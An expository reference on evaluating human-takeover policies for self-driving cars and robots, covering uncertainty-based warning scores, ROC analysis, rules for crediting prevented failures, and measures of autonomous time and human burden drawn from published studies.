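# Failures prevented against time spent autonomous: evaluation curves for human-intervention policies in driving and robotics

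## Handing control to a person, and how alarms are usually scored

A human-intervention policy, or intervention policy, is a rule that determines at each moment whether a self-driving car or robot controls itself or a person controls it. Engineers use these policies when a machine usually works well but fails in ways a person could often prevent. In a simple version, the car computes a warning score several times a second that should be high when failure is near. When the score rises above a fixed threshold, the car alerts the driver to take over.

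Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, built the warning half of such a system for a car in a driving simulator. A neural network turned each camera image, about six a second, into a steering angle. The team calculated the uncertainty of each angle and looked for a threshold at which to alert the operator. In the first five crashes they recorded, the uncertainty first passed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before the crash, which may be enough time for a driver to act. However, nobody took the wheel in the experiment, and the team examined the uncertainty only after letting the car crash.

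From here on, a time step means the shortest interval at which the machine computes its warning score, in this case one video frame. A drive is one continuous run, which ends at the goal, at a time limit or in a failure. The word also covers a robot arm's attempt to pick up a block. A takeover is one continuous stretch of human control, from the handover until the machine regains control.

An intervention policy needs both an alarm and a rule for giving control back. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, gives the usual formal definition of the alarm time, which is the first moment when a score computed from everything observed so far exceeds a threshold. That definition doesn't include a rule for giving control back. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues had such a rule for a small drone that flew through dense forest. When its score, which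 ran from 0 to 1, rose above 0.5, the drone dropped its planned path, made a set of emergency manoeuvres for three seconds, and then returned to normal planning. With a pilot in place of the emergency manoeuvres, this would be a complete intervention policy.

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but interrupts the person more often. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) argue in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that many drivers would rather have no automation than a car that occasionally asks them to take over, because they would have to watch the road constantly.

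### Where warning scores come from

Many warning scores measure disagreement among predictions. In a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then give each network the current image. The networks produce similar steering angles on roads like those in the training data, but the angles tend to spread on unfamiliar roads, such as a snowy road at night for networks trained on sunny days. The variance of the steering angles is the warning score.

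Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread out of a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. Here they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and measure how much the outputs differ. Michelmore and colleagues made 128 passes per image. For a network that produced a single angle, they took the variance of the 128 results. They also trained a network that divided the possible angles into 200 narrow ranges and gave each range a probability, which allowed a finer measure called mutual information:

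mutual information = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of the single passes

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose every pass splits its probability evenly between "left" and "right". The average is then as spread out as each pass, so the difference in entropy, which is the mutual information, is zero. If half the passes instead put all their probability on "left" and the other half put all of theirs on "right", the average is the same but no single pass has any spread, so the mutual information is high. Mutual information therefore increases when passes disagree, but not when they all share the same uncertainty.

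Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared dropout and ensembles on 265 failures of a simulated car, some due to darkness and bad weather and some to faulty driving networks. In their best configurations, dropout caught 88 to 92 percent of failures up to three seconds ahead, and ensembles caught 94 to 96 percent. The methods differed more in false alarms. Only 36 or 37 percent of dropout alarms were correct, compared with 78 to 96 percent of ensemble alarms. An ensemble of five networks was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image, while 32 dropout passes took 13.6. The study used one simulator and one driving network design, so the ranking may not hold for other vehicles.

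The alternative is to train a second model to predict the failures of the first. Hecker and colleagues split a large set of Swiss driving recordings into three equal parts and trained a driving network on the first. On the second part, they compared the network's steering and speed with the human driver's four times a second. They marked a failure wherever the two differed by more than a set margin, which in the loosest version was 10 degrees of steering or 5 kilometres an hour. They then trained a second network to predict, from the video and the recent speed and steering, whether such a failure would occur within the next two seconds, and tested it on the third part. They trained the two networks on separate recordings because a driving network makes unusually few errors on the recordings it learned from, so a predictor trained on the same ones would have too few failures to learn from.

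On the test recordings, this predictor identified failures better than dropout uncertainty did, as might be expected of a model trained for that task. But it needs recorded failures to learn from, and it learns those of one particular driving network. Researchers still build on the approach. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on successful and failed robot runs to estimate the current risk from camera images. They added a predictor that estimates the risk that would follow from the robot's next proposed action.

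Every score needs a threshold. Grewal and colleagues set theirs using only ordinary driving, so they needed no examples of failure. They ran the car in sunny weather, fitted a probability distribution to its scores, and chose a threshold that only a small share of ordinary scores should exceed, one in a hundred for dropout and one in a thousand for the ensembles. Michelmore and colleagues had labelled examples and chose their threshold from a ROC curve.

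### The four outcomes of an alarm

The team drew the 200 labelled images at random from their test set. On each image they overlaid a straight line from the centre of the car, showing the network's steering angle over about three seconds of travel. They labelled the image safe if the line stayed on the road and unsafe if it didn't. Each image was then a separate case with a known answer, and a threshold turned its warning score into a yes or a no.

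Such an alarm has four possible outcomes. An alarm on an unsafe image is a true positive, and no alarm on an unsafe image is a false negative, or miss. On a safe image an alarm is a false positive, or false alarm, and no alarm is a true negative. Statisticians call the table of the four counts a confusion matrix, and take two rates from it:

true-positive rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

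false-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

The true-positive rate is the share of unsafe images that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe images that raise one.

An invented example with ten photographs shows how the rates change. Four of the photographs are unsafe, with warning scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and six are safe, with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

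| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold adds photographs to the set that raises an alarm and removes none, so neither rate can go down. This holds because each photograph keeps its score and label whatever happens to the others. In driving, a takeover changes the rest of the drive, so later scores and labels can change too.

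### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each threshold gives one point. The curve starts at the bottom left, where nothing raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. If a score separated safe and unsafe photographs perfectly, its curve would pass through the top left corner, where every unsafe photograph raises an alarm and no safe one does.

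The diagonal from bottom left to top right shows the performance of a score that is no better than chance. An alarm raised at random on 30 percent of photographs would, on average, flag 30 percent of the unsafe ones and 30 percent of the safe ones. The two rates would be equal on average whatever percentage was chosen.

To compare scores without picking a threshold, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC or AUROC). It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for the diagonal. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counted as half.

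The four unsafe and six safe photographs make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The unsafe photograph with a score of 0.9 outranks all six safe ones. Those at 0.7 and 0.6 outrank five each, because only one safe photograph, at 0.8, scores higher. The last, at 0.3, outranks two and ties with one, which counts as half, for 2.5. The total is 18.5 of 24, or 0.77, which equals the area under the ROC curve when straight lines join its points.

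In Hanley and McNeil's example, one radiologist rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The area under the ROC curve was 0.893. Their interpretation of the area holds however the scores are distributed, so it applies to the variance of an ensemble as well as to a radiologist's ratings.

For the 200 road images, Michelmore and colleagues found an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 with the variance of the steering angle, only a little better than chance, and 0.77 with mutual information. They favoured a high true-positive rate because a missed unsafe scene can end in a crash. At their chosen threshold of 0.612, the true-positive rate was 0.81 and the false-positive rate was 0.28. In a separate test of whether the score could predict a crash three seconds ahead, the rates were 0.73 and 0.28.

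Neither rate depends on how common unsafe cases are. This makes methods easier to compare, but a person answering the alarms can't tell from the rates alone what share will be false. If 100 of the 200 images had been unsafe, rates of 0.81 and 0.28 would have meant 81 correct alarms and 28 false ones. With only 10 unsafe images, the same rates would have meant about 8 correct alarms and 53 false ones. Unsafe moments are likely to be even rarer on a real road.

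### From single images to whole drives

Researchers score driving alarms with the same tools, once they have decided what counts as a case. Grewal and colleagues split their simulations into short time windows and counted each window as a case. Researchers working on robot arms usually count each whole attempt, successful or failed, as one case. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) is a typical example. Its monitor on a real robot had an area under the curve of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.00) and a false-alarm rate of 13 percent.

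A high area over whole attempts can have a trivial cause. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms whose failures were all timeouts at 220 steps. A score that only measured how long an attempt had lasted would have been useless as a warning, yet it reached an area of 1.000 because every failed attempt ran to the limit.

The same team then calculated what would follow if each alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task. Measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts. When scored by the cost of completing the task, the monitors did not beat a robot that ran uninterrupted in any of 15 verdicts. The verdicts overlap, so they are not independent trials, and a restart in simulation differs from a human takeover. Still, the gap is large, and much of it comes from the rarity of failure. Only 11 to 14 percent of attempts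 failed in the main tests. At that rate, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would do worse than leaving the robot alone if it interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the successful attempts.

For a car, the missing quantity is mostly time. At six images a second, an hour of driving produces 21,600 images. If nearly all of them were safe and the false-positive rate of 0.28 held on the road, about 6,000 would raise an alarm, for a total of about 17 minutes. Those alarms could come as thousands of brief flickers or as a dozen long stretches, which would be very different for the driver but give the same false-positive rate.

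An operator who has to staff such a system wants to know how many crashes the takeovers would prevent and how much human time they would take. Hecker and colleagues plotted two similar quantities, the reduction in failures against the percentage of time a human drives.

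## What counts as a failure, and when it counts as prevented

The reduction in failures that Hecker and colleagues plotted needs an exact definition. The prevented fraction, P, is the number of failures that takeovers avert, divided by the number that occur when nobody takes over. If a car left to itself would crash 40 times in a set of drives, and takeovers avert 30 of those crashes, P is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. For N failures in the drives without takeovers,

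P = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ÷ N

where c is 1 for a failure that a takeover averts and 0 for any other. Crashes that a takeover causes don't enter the formula, so they need a separate count.

P depends on which events count as failures, because that determines N. It also depends on the warning window, the period before a failure in which an alarm counts as a correct warning, and on the rule for crediting a takeover with preventing a failure. Changing these definitions can give very different values of P for the same alarms on the same drives.

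### Which event to count

A collision is the obvious event to count as a failure, since people rarely dispute that one happened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, counted every contact between one of the company's self-driving cars and anything else over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. Their definition included a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. They found 18 actual contacts and estimated from simulations that 29 more would have happened if the trained operators hadn't taken over. Together, that is one contact in about 130,000 miles, so even a large test yields few failures. Counting only collisions also leaves out near misses and cars that stop in the road and can't continue.

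To include near misses, researchers often use time-to-collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) counts a value below 0.1 seconds as a failure. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses a related measure and sets the near-crash limit at 0.5 seconds. A higher limit gives more failures to study, but more of them would have ended harmlessly.

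A traffic infraction, such as running a red light, can reveal bad driving even when no other car is near. Since July 1, 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic rule, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulations. Counting infractions misses crashes in which the car broke no rule, and it includes trivial offences. A count of police notices would also depend on how often an officer was watching.

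Hecker and colleagues count a failure when the predicted steering angle or speed is too far from the human driver's. This doesn't require a crash or an offence, so ordinary recordings supply plenty of failures. But the measure can count safe driving as a failure, because two drivers can pass a parked van safely in different ways, and sometimes the human driver is the one making the mistake. It can also miss dangerous errors, since a small steering error next to an oncoming lorry could be fatal and still fall within the permitted margin.

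Many companies have instead recorded disengagements, the moments when a vehicle's self-driving mode switches off and a person takes control. On test drives that person is usually a trained safety driver.

### Disengagements as labels

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, counts disengagements as failures. Test cars rarely crash because a safety driver usually steps in first. By stepping in, the driver labels the scene as a failure without extra work. The thesis also counts automatic disengagements, in which the car's safety system detects a problem and returns control to the driver.

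Six months of BMW test drives around Munich produced 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn took the ten seconds of driving before each one and added an equal number of ten-second stretches of uninterrupted driving. He trained three networks to tell the two groups apart, each using three seconds of data at a time and making ten predictions a second. One used the car's motion (speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn), another used its planned path, and the third used images from the front camera. Accuracy was 78.8 percent with motion, 79.6 percent with planned paths and 85.1 percent with images. Averaging the three predictions raised it to 89.1 percent.

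Because each prediction needed three seconds of data, the earliest possible warning came seven seconds before the disengagement. Even then the combined score identified more than 86 percent of disengagements, with a false-positive rate below 15 percent. The planned path was a better predictor than motion at first, but motion became slightly better in the last three seconds, when the cars tended to slow down.

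These are good results for such an early warning, but half of Kuhn's stretches of driving ended in a disengagement, a far higher share than in ordinary driving. With a false-positive rate near 15 percent, the alarm would sound at about one ordinary moment in seven. Seven seconds of warning may also be too little for a driver who has stopped watching the road. Kuhn cites a simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which such drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain full control.

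A disengagement also reflects a person's judgement about what might have happened. Kuhn accepts that some would not have led to a crash. Schwall and colleagues simulated what Waymo's cars would have done without the takeover and found no contact in more than 99.9 percent of cases. Since 29 simulations ended in contact, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, and they note that only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety. A policy could predict nearly all of these disengagements and still miss all 29 that ended in simulated contact.

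California has changed its reporting rules for a similar reason. Companies used to report every deactivation of the self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Under the new rules, described in the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they report takeovers only when a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably.

A real failure may also occur without a disengagement, because the safety driver may not notice the danger. Better software probably makes drivers less able to step in when needed, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Stepping in doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists 41 disengagements that occurred in crashes.

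Using disengagements as the failure event also changes P from the share of crashes averted to the share of the safety driver's own takeovers that the policy would have requested in time.

### Failures decided many steps earlier

Using a fixed warning window assumes that every failure stays avoidable until about the same time before it happens. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives counterexamples from Atari games. In its experiments, a person watched a program learn to play and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. After about four and a half hours, a network trained on the person's decisions took over.

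Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe in each of three games and called these catastrophes "locally avoidable", because a change of action just beforehand prevents them. In Pong, the catastrophe was the paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen, and an upward move just before the zone was enough to prevent it. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote, which the player could avoid by running away.

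Losing a point in Pong is often different, because by the time the ball is about to go past, the paddle may be too far away to reach it. The decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The team called such catastrophes "non-local" and left them out of the experiments, so the person only had to recognise imminent trouble and needed no skill at the games. With non-local catastrophes excluded, the blocking network prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and cut deaths in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. These results don't show how well a person could prevent non-local catastrophes.

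Saunders and colleagues note that some driving failures can still be prevented just before they happen, while others must be prevented earlier. A car that drifts slowly out of its lane can usually be steered back at the last moment. A car that pulls out to overtake may run out of room to return to its lane several seconds before it would meet oncoming traffic. An alarm two seconds before the crash could be useful in the first case but useless in the second.

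### The latest useful takeover

Let t_c be the moment of the would-be crash, and t_e the last moment at which some manoeuvre could still avoid it. A person needs a reaction time r between receiving control and acting. The latest useful takeover therefore begins at

t* = t_e − r

For a locally avoidable crash, t_e is close to t_c. For a non-local crash it is much earlier.

The calculation is simple when a car approaches a stationary obstacle and can only brake. From speed v, with constant deceleration b, the car needs a distance of v² ÷ 2b to stop. Without braking it would cover that distance in v ÷ 2b seconds, so t_e is v ÷ 2b seconds before the crash. This gives

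t* = t_c − r − v ÷ 2b

With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 2 seconds, the takeover must begin at least 3.0 seconds before the crash at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second), and at least 4.0 seconds before it at 100 kilometres an hour. If a wet road halves the braking, those times rise to 4.0 and 6.0 seconds.

If the obstacle is a vehicle ahead moving at constant speed, v becomes the closing speed, and a takeover is useful only while the time-to-collision is at least r + v/(2b). Eggert and Puphal (2018), in *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, note that the basic time-to-collision formula works only for vehicles travelling along one line, so it doesn't cover junctions.

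For more complex traffic, researchers can use simulation to look for a way to avoid the crash. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, rewound simulated crashes at an intersection by 2.0 seconds, an interval based on research into drivers' reaction times. They first tried different settings of the same driving program. If none avoided the crash, they tried a separate policy trained to avoid collisions. They classified 134 of 511 crashes as unavoidable because both attempts failed.

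"Unavoidable" here means that these two methods found no way to avoid the crash starting two seconds before it. A longer rewind might have revealed one. But the replacement policy acted immediately, whereas a person with a two-second reaction time would have had no time left to act. Repeating the test with progressively longer rewinds would let an analyst estimate t_e for each crash and then subtract the person's reaction time.

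### The credit rule and four hard cases

From here on, a takeover counts as preventing a failure if it begins by t*, early enough for the person to act, and the person is still in control at t_c, the moment of the would-be crash. The rule assumes that a person with enough time succeeds, which isn't always true.

Suppose an alarm sounds 0.2 seconds before impact. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car is less than 3 metres from the obstacle, and the driver has no time to react. The driver may be in control when the car hits, but the takeover began after t*, so it doesn't count as preventing the failure. Without this timing condition, a policy could score a P of 1 by handing over control an instant before every crash, using almost no human time.

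Suppose the alarm sounds three minutes before the crash. The person drives for 20 seconds and hands control back, and the car crashes 160 seconds later. This takeover earns no credit either, because the machine was in control at t_c. On a real road, the brief takeover might have delayed the car enough to miss the crash, but it might equally have delayed it into a different one. Only a closed-loop test, in which takeovers change the rest of the drive, can show what would have happened. The takeover would have earned credit if the person had kept control for the whole three minutes. The rule needs no limit on how early a takeover may begin, because the extra human driving reduces the time spent autonomous.

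The person can't prevent some crashes. In 8 of Waymo's 18 actual contacts, another vehicle struck a stopped Waymo car from behind. If no manoeuvre could have avoided a crash, t* doesn't exist and no takeover earns credit. The crash still counts in N, so P can't reach 1. In the four sets of tests by Nishiyama and colleagues, the unavoidable crashes ranged from 15 of 153 in one set to 11 of 23 in another. On their labels, a perfect policy would score 0.90 on the former and 0.52 on the latter. Removing these crashes from N would raise both scores to 1, but P would then depend on someone's judgement of what was avoidable. It seems better to keep them and report the highest possible score next to P.

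A takeover can also make a crash milder without preventing it. In the dry-road example at 50 kilometres an hour, if the alarm sounds 2.5 seconds before impact, the driver spends 2 seconds reacting, brakes over the last 7 metres and hits the obstacle at about 35 kilometres an hour, with half the original energy. That could save a life, but it doesn't count as prevention when the failure event is a collision. An analyst who cares mainly about injuries could choose a more severe event, such as a contact expected to set off an airbag, which Schwall and colleagues separated out. Slowing the car enough would then count as prevention, and t* would be later.

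The table applies three credit rules to six invented crashes. In the last two, the person stays in control until t_c and could have avoided the crash.

| Crash | Any earlier alarm | Alarm 1 to 10 seconds before | Rule adopted here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm 0.2 seconds before impact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm three minutes before, control handed back | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unavoidable crash, alarm 5 seconds before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
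| Milder crash, alarm 2.5 seconds before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alarm three minutes before, person stays in control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm 5 seconds before, person stays in control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **P** | **1.00** | **0.50** | **0.33** |

Under the adopted rule, a policy that left the person in control throughout every drive would earn credit for preventing every avoidable crash, but the car would never drive itself.

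## How human involvement is counted: time, requests and effort

The autonomous fraction, A, measures what such a policy gives up. It is the time under machine control divided by the total operating time:

A = machine time ÷ (machine time + human time)

If a person controls a car for three minutes of a one-hour drive, the autonomous fraction, A, is 57 ÷ 60, or 0.95, and the human fraction, H = 1 − A, is 0.05.

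For a set of drives, A is the total machine time divided by the total operating time. Averaging each drive's fraction instead would give a short drive as much weight as a long one. If the machine controls the car for all of a 59-minute drive and a person controls it for all of a one-minute drive, A is 0.98, but the average of the two fractions is 0.50.

Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, measured what is needed to calculate A on a small electric vehicle delivering mail at the University of California, San Diego. A logging device recorded the time whenever the safety driver switched the automation off or on. The vehicle drove 89.9 kilometres autonomously in 6.9 hours. On average, it drove for 106.25 seconds before the driver intervened, and the driver then kept control for 12.46 seconds. A is therefore 106.25 ÷ (106.25 + 12.46), or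 0.90.

The machine's share in the same log is higher by distance than by time, because the vehicle moved about half as fast under the driver's control. The vehicle drove itself for 380 metres between interventions and the driver covered 23 metres, so the machine's share of the distance was 0.94. The gap between the two measures can be much wider. If a car drives itself for half an hour on a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour and a person drives for half an hour in town at 30, the machine's share is 0.79 by distance and 0.50 by time. Distance is useful for comparison with crash rates per mile, but time better measures what the person gives up.

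Counting interventions is a third way to measure human involvement. When students returned to the campus in autumn and traffic grew, interventions rose from about 28 to 38 per operating hour. Each one was slightly shorter than in summer, and A fell only from 0.90 to 0.88.

### Sixty takeovers of one second

Suppose a person controls a car for 60 seconds of a one-hour drive, either in one 60-second takeover or in 60 one-second takeovers. A is 59 ÷ 60, or 0.983, in both cases. But the short takeovers interrupt the person about once a minute, and someone who needs two seconds to react can't do anything useful in one second.

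Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use a measure of burden that separates the two cases:

burden = number of takeovers × (switching time + average length of a takeover)

The switching time covers both the handover and the return of control. If it is 10 seconds, one 60-second takeover has a burden of 1 × (10 + 60) = 70 seconds, and sixty 1-second takeovers have a burden of 60 × (10 + 1) = 660 seconds. With no switching time, both burdens would be 60 seconds.

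ThriftyDAgger trains robots to imitate a person. The robot requests a takeover when the actions proposed by an ensemble of networks vary too much, or when a learned estimate of its chance of finishing the task is low. Hoque and colleagues compared it with two older methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which request help when they predict that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger also has a stricter rule for returning control, so its takeovers are longer and less frequent. The task was to pick up a ring with a simulated arm and thread it over a peg. The table gives averages per successful attempt after training. A and the burden are calculated from the published averages, assuming a switching time of 10 time steps.

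| Method | Takeovers | Human steps | Robot steps | A | Burden (steps) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 4.00 | 19.5 | 77.5 | 0.80 | 59.5 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.73 | 12.6 | 91.7 | 0.88 | 29.9 | 11 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 1.35 | 21.3 | 84.8 | 0.80 | 34.8 | 20 of 20 |

SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger have the same A, although SafeDAgger interrupted the person three times as often. LazyDAgger has the highest A and the fewest successes. These averages leave out failed attempts, including nine of LazyDAgger's 20, because attempts that run to the time limit would inflate the step counts. An intervention curve needs an A that covers every attempt, because takeovers are meant to prevent failures.

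A user of ThriftyDAgger sets a budget, the desired share of time steps at which the robot requests a takeover. With a budget of 0.01, the method sets one threshold for unfamiliarity and one for risk, each at a value that only 1 percent of the robot's past states exceeded. In the ring task, the robot requested takeovers for unfamiliar states at 1.15 percent of steps and for risky states at 0.79 percent. Because either condition can trigger a request, the combined rate was nearly double the budget.

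The budget also limits how often takeovers begin but not how long they last. During training, the person took 43.6 steps per successful attempt and the robot took 60.0, so H was 0.42 even though the budget was one percent. The takeovers were long because the robot regained control only after its estimated risk fell below the median for its past states and its proposed action was close to the person's.

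### The share of steps or tasks with a request

Some robots need a person to answer questions but not to steer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system of this kind for robots that plan with a large language model. The model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses.

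Ren and colleagues set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on examples with known answers. They collected 400 such examples. For a target success rate of 75 percent, they chose a cut-off that would keep the correct option in about 75 percent of cases, with a small correction for the limited number of examples. For tasks with several steps, they used the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step, so the target applies to the whole task. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

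A higher target lowers the cut-off, so more options remain and there are more requests for help. Ren and colleagues varied the target from 75 to 99 percent in simulation and plotted task success against the rate of human help. The result closely resembles the intervention curve, with requests in place of time.

KnowNo was also tested in 50 trials with a real robot arm, which had to sort three toy food items according to a person's preferences after being given only some of them. The robot succeeded in 74 percent of trials, against 38 percent without help. It requested help in 58 percent of steps but in 92 percent of trials. The share of trials is bound to be higher because a trial counts if any of its steps includes a request. If requests were independent and each trial had three steps, the expected share of trials would be 1 − 0.42³, or 93 percent.

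The choice of unit also affects comparisons between methods. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo requested help in 72 percent of steps and in every trial. KnowNo's rate of requests was 14 percentage points lower by steps and 8 points lower by trials. If tasks were much longer, both methods would need help in nearly every trial, and the difference by trials would almost vanish.

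Neither percentage is enough to calculate A, which also depends on how long the arm and the person take. If the arm took 30 seconds to move an item and the person took 5 seconds to choose an option, requests in 58 percent of steps would add 2.9 seconds to the average step, for an A of 0.91. If the person instead needed a minute to understand the scene and choose, A would be 0.46.

A system's success rate can stay the same even when it needs much more human help. When its language model was replaced with the weaker GPT-3.5 in kitchen tasks, KnowNo kept its rate of correct plans at 87 percent by relying more on human help, and the share of tasks with a request rose from 67 to 86 percent.

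### Effort for each success

Where a few people look after many robots, an operator may care most about how much work gets done for each hour of human time. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose a measure called return on human effort. For N robots and M people, it is

return on human effort = (M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

The reward is a score for progress on the task, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Human time includes steering a robot remotely and performing "hard resets", in which a person restores a robot that has fallen over or dropped its object. With 100 simulated robots, the team's best method for assigning people to robots had up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

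The drawback of such a ratio is that very different fleets can have the same value. With equal numbers of robots and people, a reward of 1,000 for 99 steps of human time gives the same return as a reward of 100 for 9 steps, although the first fleet does ten times as much work. A fleet can also raise its return by cutting human time that would have prevented failures, as long as the reward falls by a smaller proportion. The team notes that in safety-critical settings the aim might instead be to minimise violations.

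Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured human seconds per success on a low-cost robot arm they had built. The arm alternated between two tasks, moving a cube from a table into a tray and moving it back. Under one rule, the arm called a person only when the cube was out of reach. The other rule added a retry limit, so the arm also called after two failures in a row. The team ran three sessions under the simple rule and two with the retry limit, each with about ten minutes of robot time.

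| | Simple rule | With retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
| Calls or other interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Robot seconds per success | 50 | 57 |
| Human seconds per success | 2.3 | 10.4 |

The retry limit caused little of the difference in human time, although human time per success was more than four times as high with it. Of the 10.4 seconds per success, 2.5 were spent setting up the cube at the start of a session and 7.1 dealing with cubes knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. Calls triggered only by the retry limit took 0.8 seconds. A single repair took 130 seconds, or 6.2 seconds for each of the 21 successes. With so few sessions, one accident can decide the comparison, and the difference in success rates was not statistically significant either (p = 0.21).

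A breakdown of human time by cause is therefore more informative than the total. Telrandhe and Sharma also propose assigning a value to human time so that the robot's scheduler can weigh it against robot time.

### Only the unnecessary time

Some researchers count only the human time that wasn't needed, because a takeover just before a crash is useful. *Traded Control Transfer for Managing Real-Time Sensor Uncertainties in Autonomous Vehicle* (Sourav and Cheng, 2024) does this in a 50-second simulation of a car with one car in front and another behind. For 11 seconds, fog corrupted readings from the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but not from its radar. The car then underestimated the gap ahead and slowed down, which let the car behind come too close.

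The warning score was the disagreement between the two sensors, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the score reached the threshold, a mathematical model of a human driver took control. The gap to the car behind had shrunk, and Sourav and Cheng measured safety by how much of the lost distance the takeover recovered. They compared this with "redundant human engagement", the share of fog-free time during which the model was in control.

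| Threshold | Safety improvement | Redundant human engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80.79% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 10.23% | 0% |

The formula for redundant engagement divides all human driving time by the fog-free time, but the zeros in the results make sense only if the numerator excludes human driving in fog. On that reading, redundant engagement is a false-positive rate measured in time.

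At the lowest threshold, the human model drove throughout, so A was 0. At the other two, it drove for at most the 11 seconds of fog, so A was at least 0.78. Redundant engagement was zero at both, so it can't show which used more human time. Measuring it also requires deciding when help was needed. That is easy in a simulation where the fog has a known start and end, but on a road it depends on whether a failure would have followed without help. The results come from one scenario, and the fog did not impair the human model's vision.

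A doesn't require this judgement because it counts all human control, necessary or not. But this means a policy that prevents failures can't reach A = 1, however good its timing.

### Watching, waiting and stopping

A person who has to watch a machine can do little else, even if the machine never needs help. Hoque and colleagues tested this in the ThriftyDAgger study with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps. Under ThriftyDAgger, participants played a memory card game between the robots' requests for help. Under another method, HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously and decided for themselves when to step in, so they did not play the card game.

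Robots took 82 percent of the combined robot and human steps under ThriftyDAgger and 81 percent under HG-DAgger. A is therefore almost the same for both, but people had enough spare attention under ThriftyDAgger to find an average of 33 pairs of cards, while HG-DAgger took all their attention. If watching counted as human control, A under HG-DAgger would be zero.

In the rest of this reference, A measures only control, not watching. The share of time in which someone must watch should be reported alongside A as a separate figure. For a car whose driver must be ready to take over at any second, that share is 1 regardless of A.

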